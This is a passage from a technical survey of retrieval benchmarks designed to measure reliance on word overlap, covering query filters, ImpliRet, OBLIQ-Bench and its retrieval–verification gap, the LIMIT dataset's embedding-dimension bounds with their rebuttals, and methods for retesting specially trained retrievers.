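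The ROUGE-L rule stops working when the gold text is long. Because L can't exceed q, the score can't exceed 2q / (q + g). If a ten-word query has a gold text of 48 words or more, its score stays below 0.35 even if it copies all ten words from the text. The rule will therefore hardly ever reject queries about whole sections. That leaves only the four-word rule, and a query that lists the text's rarest words in a new order passes that too. Kuehlkamp and colleagues report typical scores of 0.02 to 0.13 for the final queries, but these are low partly because the gold texts are long.

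A better filter would use the share of the query's vocabulary that occurs in the gold text, with each word weighted by its rarity:

$$S=\frac{\sum_{t\in q\cap g}\text{IDF}(t)}{\sum_{t\in q}\text{IDF}(t)}$$

The length of the gold text doesn't appear in this formula, although a longer text still has more chances to contain a query word. FormBench used a measure of this kind in an experiment on 1,500 queries. GPT-4o reworded each query up to three times to bring the share down to a target. These are the nDCG@10 scores on C1:

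| Queries | BM25 | Qwen3 | Qwen3, trained further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.377 | 0.238 | 0.415 |
| Reworded once | 0.294 | 0.220 | 0.372 |
| Overlap cut to 75% of the original or less | 0.135 | 0.155 | 0.267 |
| Overlap cut to 50% or less | 0.085 | 0.123 | 0.216 |

A single rewording lowered BM25's score by only 22%, so asking for a paraphrase without measuring the result still lets a system earn much of its score by matching words. With the strictest target, BM25's score fell by 77% and the open dense retrievers' scores fell by 43% to 52%. The dense retrievers may have done worse because they also rely on shared words, or because the reworded queries had lost information. The researchers had not yet independently checked whether the queries kept their meaning.

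The Wikipedia filter has the same gap. It compares only wording, so a paraphrase can pass even if it has lost the detail that made the gold text the right answer. Repeating FormBench's passage-picking test after the last rewording would catch many of these queries.

### Using BM25 to choose the queries

Kuehlkamp and colleagues measured BM25's top-1 rate only on the final queries, where it was 36.3%, and they treat that figure as proof that their filters worked. Judging the filters requires comparing it with the rate on the 2,306 generated queries before filtering. If BM25 also ranked the gold text first for 36% of those, the filters had no effect by this measure.

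Going further and deleting every query that BM25 gets right would make it circular to report that BM25 fails on the benchmark, because the remaining queries would have been chosen for that failure.

Suppose BM25 and a dense retriever each rank the gold document first for 500 of 1,000 queries, and their successes are independent. Deleting the 500 queries that BM25 gets right lowers its top-1 rate to 0% but leaves the dense retriever's at about 50%. The benchmark then makes BM25 look useless, although the two did equally well on the full set. It would also favour a dense retriever that makes different mistakes from BM25 over an equally good one that makes similar mistakes.

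Selecting queries by measured word overlap also lowers BM25's score, but the selection doesn't depend on whether BM25 succeeded on a particular query. Benchmark makers who do use BM25 to select queries should publish its score on the full set and not count its failures on the selected queries as a finding.

### Facts that have to be worked out

Dataset builders can also make word matching less useful by changing the documents instead of rewording the query. *ImpliRet* (Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) keeps its queries simple and leaves the fact needed to answer them unstated in the documents.

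| Type | In the document | In the query | Missing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | A message of 13 October 2024 about a museum visit "seven days ago" | 6 October 2024 | Subtract seven days |
| Price | One bag costs $2,000 and another is 20% cheaper | A bag for $1,600 | Multiply 2,000 by 0.8 |
| World knowledge | Lenna was at Big Ben | Somebody who was in the UK | Know where Big Ben is |

A program draws sets of 30 facts, all with different answers, so that each query has exactly one gold document. The language model Gemma 3 then writes a chat or a forum post around each fact without stating the answer. A second model tries to recover the fact from the text, and the researchers keep only the documents for which it succeeds. They also remove landmarks whose names hint at the country. With 50 sets for each combination of fact type and format, the dataset has 9,000 documents and 9,000 queries.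 A retriever searches the 1,500 documents of one type and format at a time.

The best average nDCG@10 was 14.91%, or about 0.149, for the dense retriever DRAGON+. BM25 scored 0.122. These scores are easier to interpret next to what guessing would give. The 30 chats in a set have a main speaker who appears in no other set, and the 30 forum posts answer the same opening question, so names and topic words can lead a retriever to the right set. If it finds those 30 documents and orders them at random, its expected score is:

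$$\frac{1}{30}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{1}{\log_2(i+1)}=\frac{4.54}{30}=0.151$$

DRAGON+ therefore did about as well as a system that finds the right set and then guesses. Its MRR@10 was also close, at 0.099 compared with 0.098 for guessing. Other mixtures of successes and failures could produce the same averages. Some results were clearly better than guessing. ReasonIR, a retriever trained for reasoning, scored 0.272 on forum posts about landmarks, though only 0.105 on chats about them.

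The facts are not hard to work out from the right document. When OpenAI's o4-mini was given only the gold document, its answers contained 93% of the words in the reference answers. When it was given all 30 documents in the set, that share fell to 56% overall and 15% for dates.

ImpliRet's labels should be nearly complete, because the program tracks which fact went into which document. If a model has trained on the dataset, the researchers can generate a new one. However, the text is artificial, and the dataset covers only three types of reasoning, each fairly simple. An operator could also solve much of the date problem by converting phrases such as "seven days ago" into dates before indexing the documents. This would improve retrieval, but it wouldn't help with hidden properties that no simple rule can compute.

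### Starting from a hidden attribute

In *OBLIQ-Bench*, Tchuindjo, Shah and Khattab (2026) looked in real documents for properties that the wording expresses barely or not at all. They call a query oblique if a document's relevance to it depends on such a property. For example, a tweet can mock people who treat a war as entertainment without mentioning mockery or entertainment.

Asking a model to write queries for randomly chosen documents would tend to produce easy paraphrases. It would also leave the other relevant documents unlabelled. OBLIQ-Bench therefore starts with the whole corpus:

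1. A person names a hidden attribute, such as the opinion a tweet implies or the mistake an AI makes in a chat.
2. A language model reads every document once and describes the attribute's value in a few words or sentences.
3. Models group the documents whose descriptions mean nearly the same thing. They compare the descriptions and not the documents themselves.
4. A model writes a query for each group, under instructions to avoid the source's vocabulary and identifying details. The group's members become the gold documents, usually after another check.
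5. After running the retrievers, the researchers pool the top results and have a model judge the unlabelled ones.

Reading each document once takes far less work than judging it against every query. The Twitter task has 281 queries and 72,122 tweets, so covering every pair would take about 20.3 million judgments, compared with 72,122 readings.

### The five tasks

| Task | What the query looks for | Queries | Documents | Gold documents per query | After pooling |
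|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter-Conflict | Tweets that imply a given opinion about a war | 281 | 72,122 | 9.8 | 14.0 |
| WildChat Errors | Chat logs in which an AI makes a given kind of mistake | 40 | 507,729 | 18.9 | 21.9 |
| Math Meta-Program | Problems solved by the same reasoning step | 151 | 3,508 | 13.5 | 14.3 |
| Writing-Style | Texts by the same author on other subjects | 512 | 10,389 | 9.0 | Not pooled |
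| Congress Hearings | A half-remembered exchange in a US congressional hearing | 254 | 213,650 | 1.0 | Not pooled |

In the Twitter task, one query is for tweets that implicitly link rising energy costs to fighting abroad and blocked shipping. In one relevant tweet, a customer complains to a pet shop about the price of dog food and asks whether it is "coming through the Strait of Hormuz". A tweet saying outright that trouble in the strait could raise prices counts as irrelevant, because only the 7,918 tweets that GPT-5 classified as implicit can be gold documents. This rule is fair because the queries specify implicit tweets, but a retriever that identifies the opinion correctly can still score low by ignoring the word "implicitly". LateOn, a small late-interaction model, often returned tweets that stated the opinion openly.

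The mathematics problems come from university competitions, a journal and qualifying exams. GPT-5 read each problem with its solution and summarised the decisive idea in at most 20 words, without terms from the field. For one query about drawing white and black balls from an urn, a problem about a random walk is relevant, while another problem about balls and urns is irrelevant because its solution depends on a different idea.

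The Writing-Style task needs no model annotation, because the author of each text is known. Its creators cut posts by 64 researchers into snippets and removed the names. For each query, they hid the other snippets taken from the same post. They added texts of similar length from LWN.net, LessWrong and Quanta Magazine as distractors.

The Congress task skips the grouping, since each query describes a single passage. A model writes about 200 words in the style of a forum post by someone trying to remember the exchange. The post leaves out names and dates, and may include one or two false details. Another pass removes any remaining identifiers. This step seems to matter, since the generated Congress queries that *OBLIQ-IR* (2026) used for training shared considerably more vocabulary with their sources than OBLIQ-Bench's did.

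It is uncertain how closely such invented memories resemble real ones. *DS@GT at TREC TOT 2025* (2026) reports that generated recollections of Wikipedia pages gave retrieval scores similar to those of a TREC track's official queries, although a dense retriever found more gold documents in its first 1,000 results with the official queries. This is encouraging for generated recollections in general, but people may forget a hearing in different ways from those specified in a prompt.

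### One query from start to finish

One WildChat query is for conversations in which "the AI flip-flops about whether it can make pictures". The steps below show how the pipeline produces such a query. The labels in steps 2 and 3 are invented for illustration.

1. The researchers choose the attribute, which is the way an AI fails to do what the user asked. The corpus consists of English conversations from 2025, without the name of the AI model or other metadata.
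2. GPT-5.4-nano, a small and cheap model, reads all 507,729 conversations and flags 14,743 of them (2.9%). In one, the assistant agrees that it can make images. When the user asks for a gorilla with a pencil for a torso, it replies that it can't create images. The model might label this "contradicts itself about making images".
3. An embedding model groups similar labels, and GPT-5 merges the ones that clearly mean the same. "Claims and denies image ability" would join the first label, while "refuses to draw" should stay separate. Another prompt rejects a failure type if an existing query already covers it.
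4. GPT-5 writes the query and grades each conversation in the group. A final check keeps only those with the top grade, 2, as gold documents.
5. The retrievers search for the query, and a model judges the unlabelled conversations among their top results. It accepts a conversation only if the AI fails in the way the query describes.

In one irrelevant conversation, a user asks whether the AI can generate images, and the AI answers that it can't. This conversation is about making images, as is the relevant one. The contradiction distinguishes the two, and no single word expresses it.

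The ban on source vocabulary in the WildChat prompt applies to the descriptions from step 2, not to the conversations, so a query can still share words with its gold documents, as this one shares "image". This does no harm when the distractors contain the same words.

### Cost and completeness compared with human work

Language models save the most money on reading and judging. The table compares similar kinds of work, using human times from Rybak and colleagues and from FormBench. The last row is an estimate that assumes one minute of human reading per conversation and four characters per token.

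| Work | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Produce a query with a gold passage | 75.5 seconds to find a passage for an existing question | 1.6 cents to write and filter a query for an existing passage |
| Rank three passages for a query | About 3 minutes of an expert's time | 0.8 cents |
| Read every WildChat conversation once | About 8,500 hours | About 530 million tokens |

Paying people to read half a million WildChat conversations for 40 queries would be too expensive, so the realistic alternative is to have them judge only what retrievers find. Tchuindjo and colleagues don't report the cost of their pipeline, which includes the time experts spent supervising every step.

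Experts' rankings mostly supported the models' judgments on FormBench. A materials chemistry expert who helped make the benchmark ranked the gold passage above both distractors for 78.6% of 200 queries, compared with 85.7% for GPT-4o. Four outside scientists ranked it first in 93.1% of 72 judgments. But these results only show that the gold passage usually ranks above two particular distractors. Other passages might answer the question as well, especially neighbouring ones from the same patent, and FormBench counts them as irrelevant in its main score.

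OBLIQ-Bench's labels are more complete because the first reading covers every document, whether or not a retriever can find it. Pooling alone would work badly here, since the retrievers find few of the relevant documents. But the first reading also misses many of them. On the Twitter task, pooling raised the average number of relevant tweets per query from 9.8 to 14.0. Pooling may have missed others, so the original labels contained at most 70% of the relevant tweets. The upper limit was 86% for WildChat and 94% for mathematics. The experts who relabelled BRIGHT's forum questions found gaps of similar size in its human labels.

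Part of the loss comes from prompt design. The WildChat prompt limits the model to one failure per conversation, so if an AI ignores a word limit and also contradicts itself, only one mistake gets a label. Letting the model list several values of the attribute would fix this. Relabelling also risks adding false matches, since Yu and colleagues found that shared words can raise a model's relevance grades. On Twitter, the most likely false matches are tweets that openly state the opinion in the query's own words.

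People can estimate how many failures the first reading missed by checking a random sample of the unflagged conversations for any failure, since a random conversation has almost no chance of matching one particular query. If 10 out of 500 (2%) contained a failure, about 9,900 of the 492,986 unflagged conversations would contain one, compared with the 14,743 that the model flagged.

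## Checking that a test is hard for the intended reason

BM25 scores 0.000 on OBLIQ-Bench's Congress task, whose queries describe half-remembered exchanges from congressional hearings. Tchuindjo and colleagues wrote the queries to share little wording with their gold passages, so they hoped for a low score. But BM25 would also score low if the wrong passages were labelled as gold. A tester has to rule out other explanations like this before attributing the score to the difference in wording.

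| Other explanation | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing labels | A page that answers the query counts as irrelevant | People judge a sample of the top results without seeing the labels |
| Vague queries | "What day did the battle start?" fits many battles | Someone tries to pick the gold document from among close distractors |
| Unnatural text | A document lists dozens of unrelated things that a person likes | Retrievers search the same documents with queries that share their words |
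| A limit of the retriever unrelated to words | The vectors are too small to keep all the documents apart | The tester changes the wording and nothing else |

A plain technical fault is possible too, and may explain the near-zero scores of commercial models on FormBench.

### The retrieval–verification gap

Having a careful reader rank the candidates tests the labels and the clarity of the queries together. If the reader puts the gold documents above close distractors, the query is clear enough and the labels are reasonable. Tchuindjo and colleagues use a language model as the reader and measure how far it outscores the retrievers. For a task t and a metric Q, the retrieval–verification gap is:

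$$\text{gap}(t)=\max_{m\in M}Q(m,t)-\max_{r\in R}Q(r,t)$$

M is a set of powerful models that read the query and the documents together, however much compute that takes. R is a set of systems efficient enough to search a large corpus. A large gap means that the relevant documents are easy to recognise but hard to find.

A powerful model can't read the whole corpus for every query, so the researchers estimate its score from a pool of K candidates that retrievers have fetched. They do this in two ways:

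- **Lower bound:** the model ranks the pool as it is, without the gold documents that the retrievers missed.
- **Upper bound:** the researchers add every missing gold document, shuffle the pool, and have the model rank it again.

Suppose a query has ten gold documents and the pool contains four of them. A perfect reader would get a Recall@10 of 0.4 on the original pool and 1 after the six missing documents are added. A real system could reach 0.4 today by reranking the pool, while the higher score estimates what the reader could do if the search found every gold document.

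The upper figure slightly overstates the reader's performance, because some document outside the pool might have misled it. Tchuindjo and colleagues therefore enlarged the pools for three tasks. GPT-5.2 still scored far above Gemini-Embedding-2, the strongest dense retriever in the study, when both ranked enlarged pools of the same size. The comparison favored Gemini, because its pools left out its own top results, which would have been its hardest distractors.

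Pool size matters because some models that read the whole pool at once fail as it grows. In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to read a whole pool of documents at once and name the relevant one. On MS MARCO, it succeeded on 95.8% of queries when the pool held 500 documents, but on only 0.2% when it held 10,000. Changes to the model's attention mechanism raised the success rate at 10,000 documents to 20.0%.

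GPT-5.2 avoids such long inputs by ranking documents in a tournament. It ranks shuffled batches of 20 and keeps the top four from each, repeating this until the remaining documents fit into one batch. A pool of 300 documents takes 15 + 3 + 1 = 19 calls. Even a model that ranks every batch perfectly can lose points, because only four documents advance from a batch that contains six gold ones.

### Scores on OBLIQ-Bench and older benchmarks

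The table gives nDCG@10, using the labels extended by pooling for the first three tasks. The search agent is GPT-5.2 running four searches with Gemini-Embedding-2 and reading 25 results from each. The reader is GPT-5.2 ranking about 300 candidates that include all the gold documents. The gap is the reader's score minus the best score among the other systems.

| Task | BM25 | Best single search | Search agent | Reader | Gap |
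|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter-Conflict | 0.002 | 0.132 | 0.215 | 0.436 | 0.221 |
| WildChat Errors | 0.006 | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.431 | 0.318 |
| Math Meta-Program | 0.029 | 0.147 | 0.207 | 0.329 | 0.122 |
| Writing-Style | 0.077 | 0.164 | 0.061 | 0.515 | 0.351 |
| Congress Hearings | 0.000 | 0.083 | 0.183 | 0.913 | 0.730 |

A random ordering of the reader's candidates would score at most about 0.07 on any task, so adding the gold documents doesn't by itself explain the reader's scores.

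Congress is the clearest case. The reader put the right passage in its top ten for 95.7% of queries, and the agent did so for 18.5%. The agent's recall was still 18.5% at 100 results, so for most queries it never found the passage. LateOn, a late-interaction model with only 149 million parameters, had the best single search on Congress. Gemini-Embedding-2 was best on the other four tasks.

On the mathematics task, the reader scores only 0.329, so much of the retrievers' difficulty doesn't come from search. GPT-5 labelled each problem after reading its solution, while the reader saw only the problems. Giving the reader the solutions raised its score to 0.473. Retrievers on this task therefore have to work out from a problem's statement how someone would solve it.

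A more elaborate search method can make retrieval worse. On Writing-Style, Gemini's score fell from 0.164 to 0.018 when GPT-5.2 rewrote the query once, probably because the rewrite kept the topic but lost the author's style.

Missing labels made Twitter-Conflict look harder than it is. With the labels from before pooling, Gemini scored 0.068, about half its later score. But the reader's score also rose with the new labels, partly because its own top results were among those pooled, and the gap between the two grew from 0.190 to 0.221. On WildChat and mathematics, the gap changed by less than 0.01.

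The reader scores only about 0.43 on Twitter-Conflict and WildChat even when it is given every gold document. Vague queries, doubtful labels and the tournament could all contribute to the low scores. People could narrow down the cause by judging the documents that the reader ranked near the top but that are labeled irrelevant.

Most older benchmarks have much smaller gaps. On Touché 2020, FiQA, BrowseComp-Plus and CRUMB's StackExchange task, strong dense retrievers or agents reached much of the reader's score. The exception was AoPS, the competition mathematics part of BRIGHT, where Gemini-Embedding-2 scored 0.20 and the reader 0.84. That gap of 0.64 is larger than the gap on four of the five OBLIQ-Bench tasks. AoPS documents include solutions, which probably makes a shared theorem easier to recognise than in OBLIQ-Bench's mathematics task.

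A benchmark can still be solvable by matching words when the gap between the retrievers' and the reader's scores is small. If the gold documents repeat the query's words and the distractors don't, the retrievers and the reader will both score well.

### When related models write the labels and check them

For Twitter-Conflict, WildChat and mathematics, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4-nano did the labelling, and GPT-5.2, from the same company, acted as the reader. If the models make the same mistakes about what counts as irony, the reader's mistakes are scored as correct and the ceiling is too high.

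Two of the five tasks have labels that no model decided. Writing-Style uses authorship, and Congress uses the known passage. These two tasks have the largest gaps, so agreement between GPT models can't be the general explanation for the gap.

Writing-Style is better evidence than Congress, because people wrote its queries too. A language model wrote the Congress queries, and a related model may find them unusually easy to match. But Writing-Style may have a leak of its own, because its snippets come from researchers' posts, and GPT-5.2 may have seen some of those posts in training with the authors' names attached.

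For the other three tasks, the amount of inflation is unknown. Some of it should cancel out, because the search agent also uses GPT-5.2 to choose among its results and would benefit from the same shared preferences. Running the tournament with a strong model from another company would give a direct estimate. If that model scores much lower, people should judge the documents the two readers disagree on, without seeing either ranking.

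### LIMIT, where the words already match

An embedding model can also score far below a language model when wording isn't the problem. In the LIMIT dataset, the query "who likes X?" uses the same words as its two gold documents. Weller and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro all 46 documents of the small version and all 1,000 queries, and it answered every query correctly in a single response. The best embedding model had a Recall@2 below 60%.

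The dataset's difficulty comes from the pattern of its labels. Weller and colleagues wanted nearly every pair of documents to be the right answer to some query. They wanted 1,000 queries, so they chose 46 documents, which form 46 × 45 / 2 = 1,035 pairs. Each document is a profile of one person. For each query, they gave one attribute, such as liking Hawaiian pizza, to both people in a pair. They then added random attributes from a list of 1,850 to every profile, keeping each profile under 50 attributes. The full version adds 49,954 people who are not relevant to any query.

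In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) measured the share of gold documents that each system ranks in its top two on the full version. BM25 found 91.7% and the late-interaction model GTE-ModernColBERT 52.5%, but Qwen3-Embedding-4B found only 1.5%. Embedding models do only a little better when more results are counted. *Retrieval Faces Hard Limits* reports Recall@100 of 19% for Promptriever, 16% for GritLM and about 10% for Gemini Embeddings.

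### Why the number of dimensions sets a limit

The minimum that Weller and colleagues proved for the size of the vectors comes from counting query vectors. A query's vector decides which documents come out on top, and a space with few dimensions has room for only so many clearly different query vectors. Their proof takes n document vectors of length 1 in d dimensions. It assumes that for every set S of k documents, some query vector u_S of length 1 scores all of S at least 2γ above everything else. The proof has four steps:

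1. Take two different sets, S and T. Pick a document i that is only in S and a document j that is only in T. Then u_S scores i at least 2γ above j, and u_T scores j at least 2γ above i. Adding the two inequalities gives:

$$(u_S-u_T)\cdot(v_i-v_j)\ge 4\gamma$$

2. Two vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart, so the length of v_i − v_j is at most 2. A dot product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, so u_S and u_T must be at least 2γ apart.

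3. Balls of radius γ around all the query vectors therefore don't overlap. Each of them fits inside one ball of radius 1 + γ around the origin. There is one small ball for each of the C(n, k) possible sets, and the volume of a ball in d dimensions grows with the d-th power of its radius, so:

$$\binom{n}{k}\gamma^d\le(1+\gamma)^d$$

4. Dividing by γ^d and taking logarithms gives d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ).

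For 100 documents and two per query, there are 4,950 possible pairs. With a γ of 0.1, the bound is ln 4,950 / ln 11 = 8.51 / 2.40 = 3.55, so the vectors need at least 4 dimensions. For a million documents, they need at least 12 dimensions.

In practice, the vectors need more dimensions than these minimums. When Weller and colleagues adjusted the vectors directly to fit all the pairs among 100 documents, they needed over 18 dimensions. They extrapolate from small experiments like this to estimate that 4,096 dimensions would cover all the pairs among about 250 million documents.

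### Replies to the dimension argument

Several replies in 2026 showed that LIMIT needs very few dimensions. S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings*, point out that 2k + 1 are enough if no query has more than k gold documents. That makes 5 for LIMIT, regardless of the size of the corpus. The construction numbers the documents and gives document j the vector (1, j, j², j³, j⁴). The query's vector then holds the coefficients of a polynomial that is positive only at the gold documents. If these are numbers 3 and 7, such a polynomial is:

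$$-(x-2.5)(x-3.5)(x-6.5)(x-7.5)$$

It equals 3.9 at both 3 and 7 and is negative at every other whole number (−14.1 at 5, for example).

This is consistent with the bound from Weller and colleagues, which requires a clear gap between the scores, whereas the polynomial only has to be positive or negative. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) analyses this kind of construction after scaling its vectors to length 1. For 46 documents, they guarantee a margin of only about 0.00000001, which tiny errors in the vectors would erase.

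They also showed that a robust solution, one with nearly the largest possible margin, needs a number of dimensions proportional to k log(n/k), where n is the number of documents and k is the number of gold documents per query. The bound from Weller and colleagues was slightly too low. Because the requirement grows only logarithmically with the size of the collection, vectors of about 1,000 numbers can serve huge collections. With two gold documents per query, going from a thousand documents to a million roughly doubles the number of dimensions needed.

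Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *R^{2k} is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval*, likewise conclude that the problem is learning good vectors. The conference version by Wang and colleagues adds an upper limit on the score gap. If all the document vectors are at right angles to each other, the best query vector for k of them scores each at 1/√k and the rest at 0, and in a large corpus no arrangement does noticeably better. For k = 100, the largest gap is therefore about 0.1. Weller and colleagues assumed a gap of 0.2 when they calculated that returning any 100 of a million documents takes at least 425 dimensions. No number of dimensions can produce a gap that large, so the figure is of little use for deciding how large vectors should be. LIMIT, with k = 2, isn't affected.

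If five dimensions can be enough, models with thousands must fail for other reasons. Weller and colleagues tested whether the unusual text caused the failures by training a model on similar profiles with different attributes. Its Recall@10 rose from almost nothing to at most 2.8%, so they rejected this explanation. S and colleagues disagree. They fine-tuned Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B on part of LIMIT's queries, and Recall@10 on the remaining queries rose from about 1% to 40%.

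Much of that gain may come from a different shortcut. All of LIMIT's gold documents are among the same 46, so a model can learn from the training queries to return those documents for any query. Ranking those 46 first in random order would give an average Recall@10 of 22% (10/46) and a Recall@50 of 100%. The fine-tuned model's Recall@50 was also 100%. On a version with new attributes, a model fine-tuned on LIMIT found no gold documents in its top 100. Training on queries that name two attributes gives better evidence that the unusual text matters. It raised Recall@10 on LIMIT to 57%, and Recall@50 stayed at 86%, so the model hadn't simply learned to return the same 46 documents.

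Another possible cause is the number of distractors. S and colleagues found that the scores of irrelevant documents roughly follow a normal distribution, and they measure how far the relevant ones stand out from it:

$$G=\frac{\mu_+-\mu_-}{\sigma_-}$$

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the average scores of relevant and irrelevant documents, and σ₋ is the standard deviation of the irrelevant documents' scores. With a G of 3, about one irrelevant document in 740 outscores a typical relevant one. That is about 67 documents in the full LIMIT corpus, but rarely even one in the small version. A low score on a large corpus can therefore come from a weak signal and many distractors, even if every query uses the right words.

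### Telling vector size from word dependence

The synonym version of small LIMIT isolates the effect of wording, because it changes only the words the documents use for the attributes. Each query still has the same two gold documents, and the models' vectors are the same size. Any limit set by the number of dimensions depends only on those two factors, so it can't explain a difference in results between the versions.

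The drops of over 89% for BM25 and 38.9% for Qwen3 must therefore come from the new words. Qwen3's failures on the original version must have another cause, because there the query and its gold documents use the same word. Qwen3 therefore has two separate faults, while BM25 mainly has trouble with the new words. A single score on either version would mix up Qwen3's two faults.

The percentages measure word dependence only approximately. Some replacements kept part of the original wording, such as "underwater diving" for "scuba diving". Others used a broader term, which made the query a less exact match even for a human reader.

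A tester could also mistake limits other than vector size for word dependence. *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* (2026) proves a trade-off that adding dimensions doesn't remove, and connects it to the SugarCrepe++ captions, where models have to accept paraphrases and reject near-copies. In *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) prove that for some patterns of relevance, a single vector per text must be exponentially larger than an equally capable set of several vectors. On their benchmark, ANDOR, fine-tuning improved single-vector models only marginally but multi-vector models substantially.

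Adding a late-interaction model to a comparison can therefore help detect such limits. If it succeeds where single-vector models fail, the single vector may be the bottleneck. But late interaction also makes it easy to match a query word with the same word in a document, so this inference is safest when the gold documents don't repeat the query's words.

### Good query vectors that models fail to learn

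In October 2026, Wikum and colleagues tested directly whether the document vectors or the query vectors are at fault. They froze the document vectors and computed the best recall that any query vector could achieve with them:

$$c_{\text{geom}}=\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\max_{u}\ \text{recall}\big(\text{Top}_{|G(q)|}(u),\,G(q)\big)\right]$$

G(q) is the set of gold documents for query q, and Top takes as many results as there are gold documents. The search for a good vector u used the gold labels and an older ranking method that looks for a direction in which every gold document scores above every other document. The recall this method reaches is a lower bound on the true maximum recall.

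They then fine-tuned Qwen3-Embedding-4B on some of each dataset's queries and tested it on the rest.

| Dataset | Training queries | Best vectors found | Before fine-tuning | After, on training queries | After, on new queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMIT | 700 | 1.000 | 0.015 | 1.000 | 0.068 |
| BRIGHT, biology | 72 | 0.954 | 0.073 | 0.972 | 0.189 |
| BRIGHT, AoPS | 77 | 1.000 | 0.034 | 0.994 | 0.310 |
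| FiQA | 5,500 | 0.995 | 0.455 | 0.824 | 0.363 |
| SciFact | 809 | 1.000 | 0.632 | 1.000 | 0.766 |
| TREC-COVID | 35 | 0.737 | 0.480 | 0.583 | 0.470 |

Suitable query vectors exist for almost every query, even with DistilBERT, a much smaller model. TREC-COVID is the main exception, because its queries have almost 500 gold documents each. In most of these datasets, the fine-tuned model learned the training queries nearly perfectly but did far worse on new queries. On LIMIT, it scored barely above the 2/46, or 0.043, that guessing among the 46 recurring gold documents would give.

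The results rule out vector size as the main obstacle on these datasets, but they are weaker evidence that good query encoders are hard to learn. Most parts of BRIGHT had fewer than 100 training queries, too few to teach a model much about unfamiliar questions. On FiQA, which had 5,500, fine-tuning worsened results on new queries, which suggests that the training method overfits. Wikum and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up accounts for some of the gap.

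A tester can't use the ceiling to detect bad labels either. The search for u can adjust 2,560 numbers to fit a handful of documents, so it would probably succeed for a random handful too. The tester can check this by computing the ceiling for random sets of documents. If those ceilings are just as high, the original one shows only that vectors this large can fit a few documents, even ones chosen at random.

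Wikum and colleagues also prove that learning a query encoder can be hard in principle. In their invented task, each document has a binary code, and each bit of the correct document's code depends on whether the query contains an odd or even number of certain keywords. Suppose one bit depends on "waterproof" and "insulated". "Waterproof insulated jacket" contains both, so the bit is 0, while "lightweight waterproof jacket" contains one, so the bit is 1. Changing one word can therefore match the query to entirely different documents.

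A small neural network could represent the perfect encoder for this task. But a learner that uses only averages over the training data would need exponentially more measurements as the vocabulary grows. Common training methods behave like such learners under certain conditions. A program that uses individual examples could solve the task quickly, with about two examples per keyword and ordinary linear algebra. People's searches rarely work like this, since swapping one word usually preserves most of the meaning. The theorem shows that such an obstacle can exist, but not that real retrievers face it.

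### A checklist for a new test set

A test set is ready for measuring word dependence if it passes these checks:

1. **Index.** Searching for a gold document with its own full text returns that document first.
2. **Labels.** People have judged a sample of top results from several kinds of retriever without seeing the labels, and the ranking of systems stays the same with their judgments.
3. **Queries.** A reader can pick the gold document from close distractors, using the final wording of the query.
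4. **Gap.** A strong reader scores well above every retriever on completed pools, and still does when the pools grow.
5. **Independence.** The gap remains when the reader comes from a different company than the model that wrote the labels.
6. **Guessing.** Scores are well above what a system would get by finding the right topic, or the documents that are often gold, and then guessing.
7. **Wording.** A twin version has the same documents and labels but more shared words, and retrievers do clearly better on it. If they fail on both versions, the cause lies elsewhere.
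8. **Style.** Any rewriting by a language model covers the distractors as well as the gold documents.
9. **Exact words.** Some items depend on a name, a number or a "not", so that avoiding shared words doesn't pay.

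## Retesting newer and specially trained retrievers

Even a test set that passes all of these checks can overstate a retriever's quality if the developers trained the retriever on examples made in the same way. The retriever may have learned the habits of one query-writing prompt or one kind of edit. A retest shows whether the gain carries over to other material:

1. Train two copies of the same starting model, one with the special examples and one with an equal amount of ordinary training data.
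2. Score both copies and the starting model on new items made in the same way as the special examples.
3. Score them on a hard set with a different construction and different documents.
4. Score them on ordinary search, including queries in which an exact name or number decides relevance.

Any further training can change a model's scores, whatever the examples contain, so the table compares the specially trained copy with the ordinary one.

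| Same construction | Different construction | Ordinary search | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | Better | No worse | The training taught something general |
| Better | No better | No worse | The model learned the construction |
| Better | No better | Worse | The model learned the construction at the expense of general search |

*SmallReason-ColBERT* reports part of such a retest. Its developers trained a late-interaction model with 32 million parameters on nearly 3 million examples aimed at queries that need reasoning. The model's average on BRIGHT rose from 18.16 to 21.41. On NanoBEIR, a reduced version of BEIR with 13 datasets of about 50 queries each, its average fell from 60.47 to 60.00, a change too small to interpret with so few queries.

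More than half of the BRIGHT gain came from the two coding tasks, and scores on the seven StackExchange tasks rose by only 2.4 points on average. On OBLIQ-Bench, the trained model averaged 3.66, below the 4.70 of Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B. The developers didn't test the starting model there, so the training could have raised or lowered that score. They also didn't train a second copy on ordinary data for comparison.

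### OBLIQ-IR and its training prompts

*OBLIQ-IR* (September 2026) introduced a dense retriever with 3 billion parameters, trained for the kind of query in OBLIQ-Bench. For most of the 154,361 training rows, the language model Qwen3.6 27B described a hidden attribute of a document, then wrote a query for that attribute while avoiding the document's names and rare words. OBLIQ-Bench's makers had used much the same procedure with GPT-5. OBLIQ-IR's developers also took the documents from the benchmark's corpora, but they didn't train on its queries or labels.

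The prompts follow four of the five tasks closely:

| Task | What the benchmark's query looks for | What the training prompt asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter-Conflict | Tweets that imply an opinion about a war | The tweet's implicit stance, skipping tweets that state it openly |
| Math Meta-Program | Problems solved by the same reasoning step | The problem's "META-PROGRAM" |
| Writing-Style | Texts by the same author on other subjects | Stylistic habits, without the author or topic |
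| Congress Hearings | A half-remembered exchange, without names or dates | A fuzzy recollection, without names, dates or exact phrases |
| WildChat Errors | Chats in which an AI makes a given mistake | No training queries |

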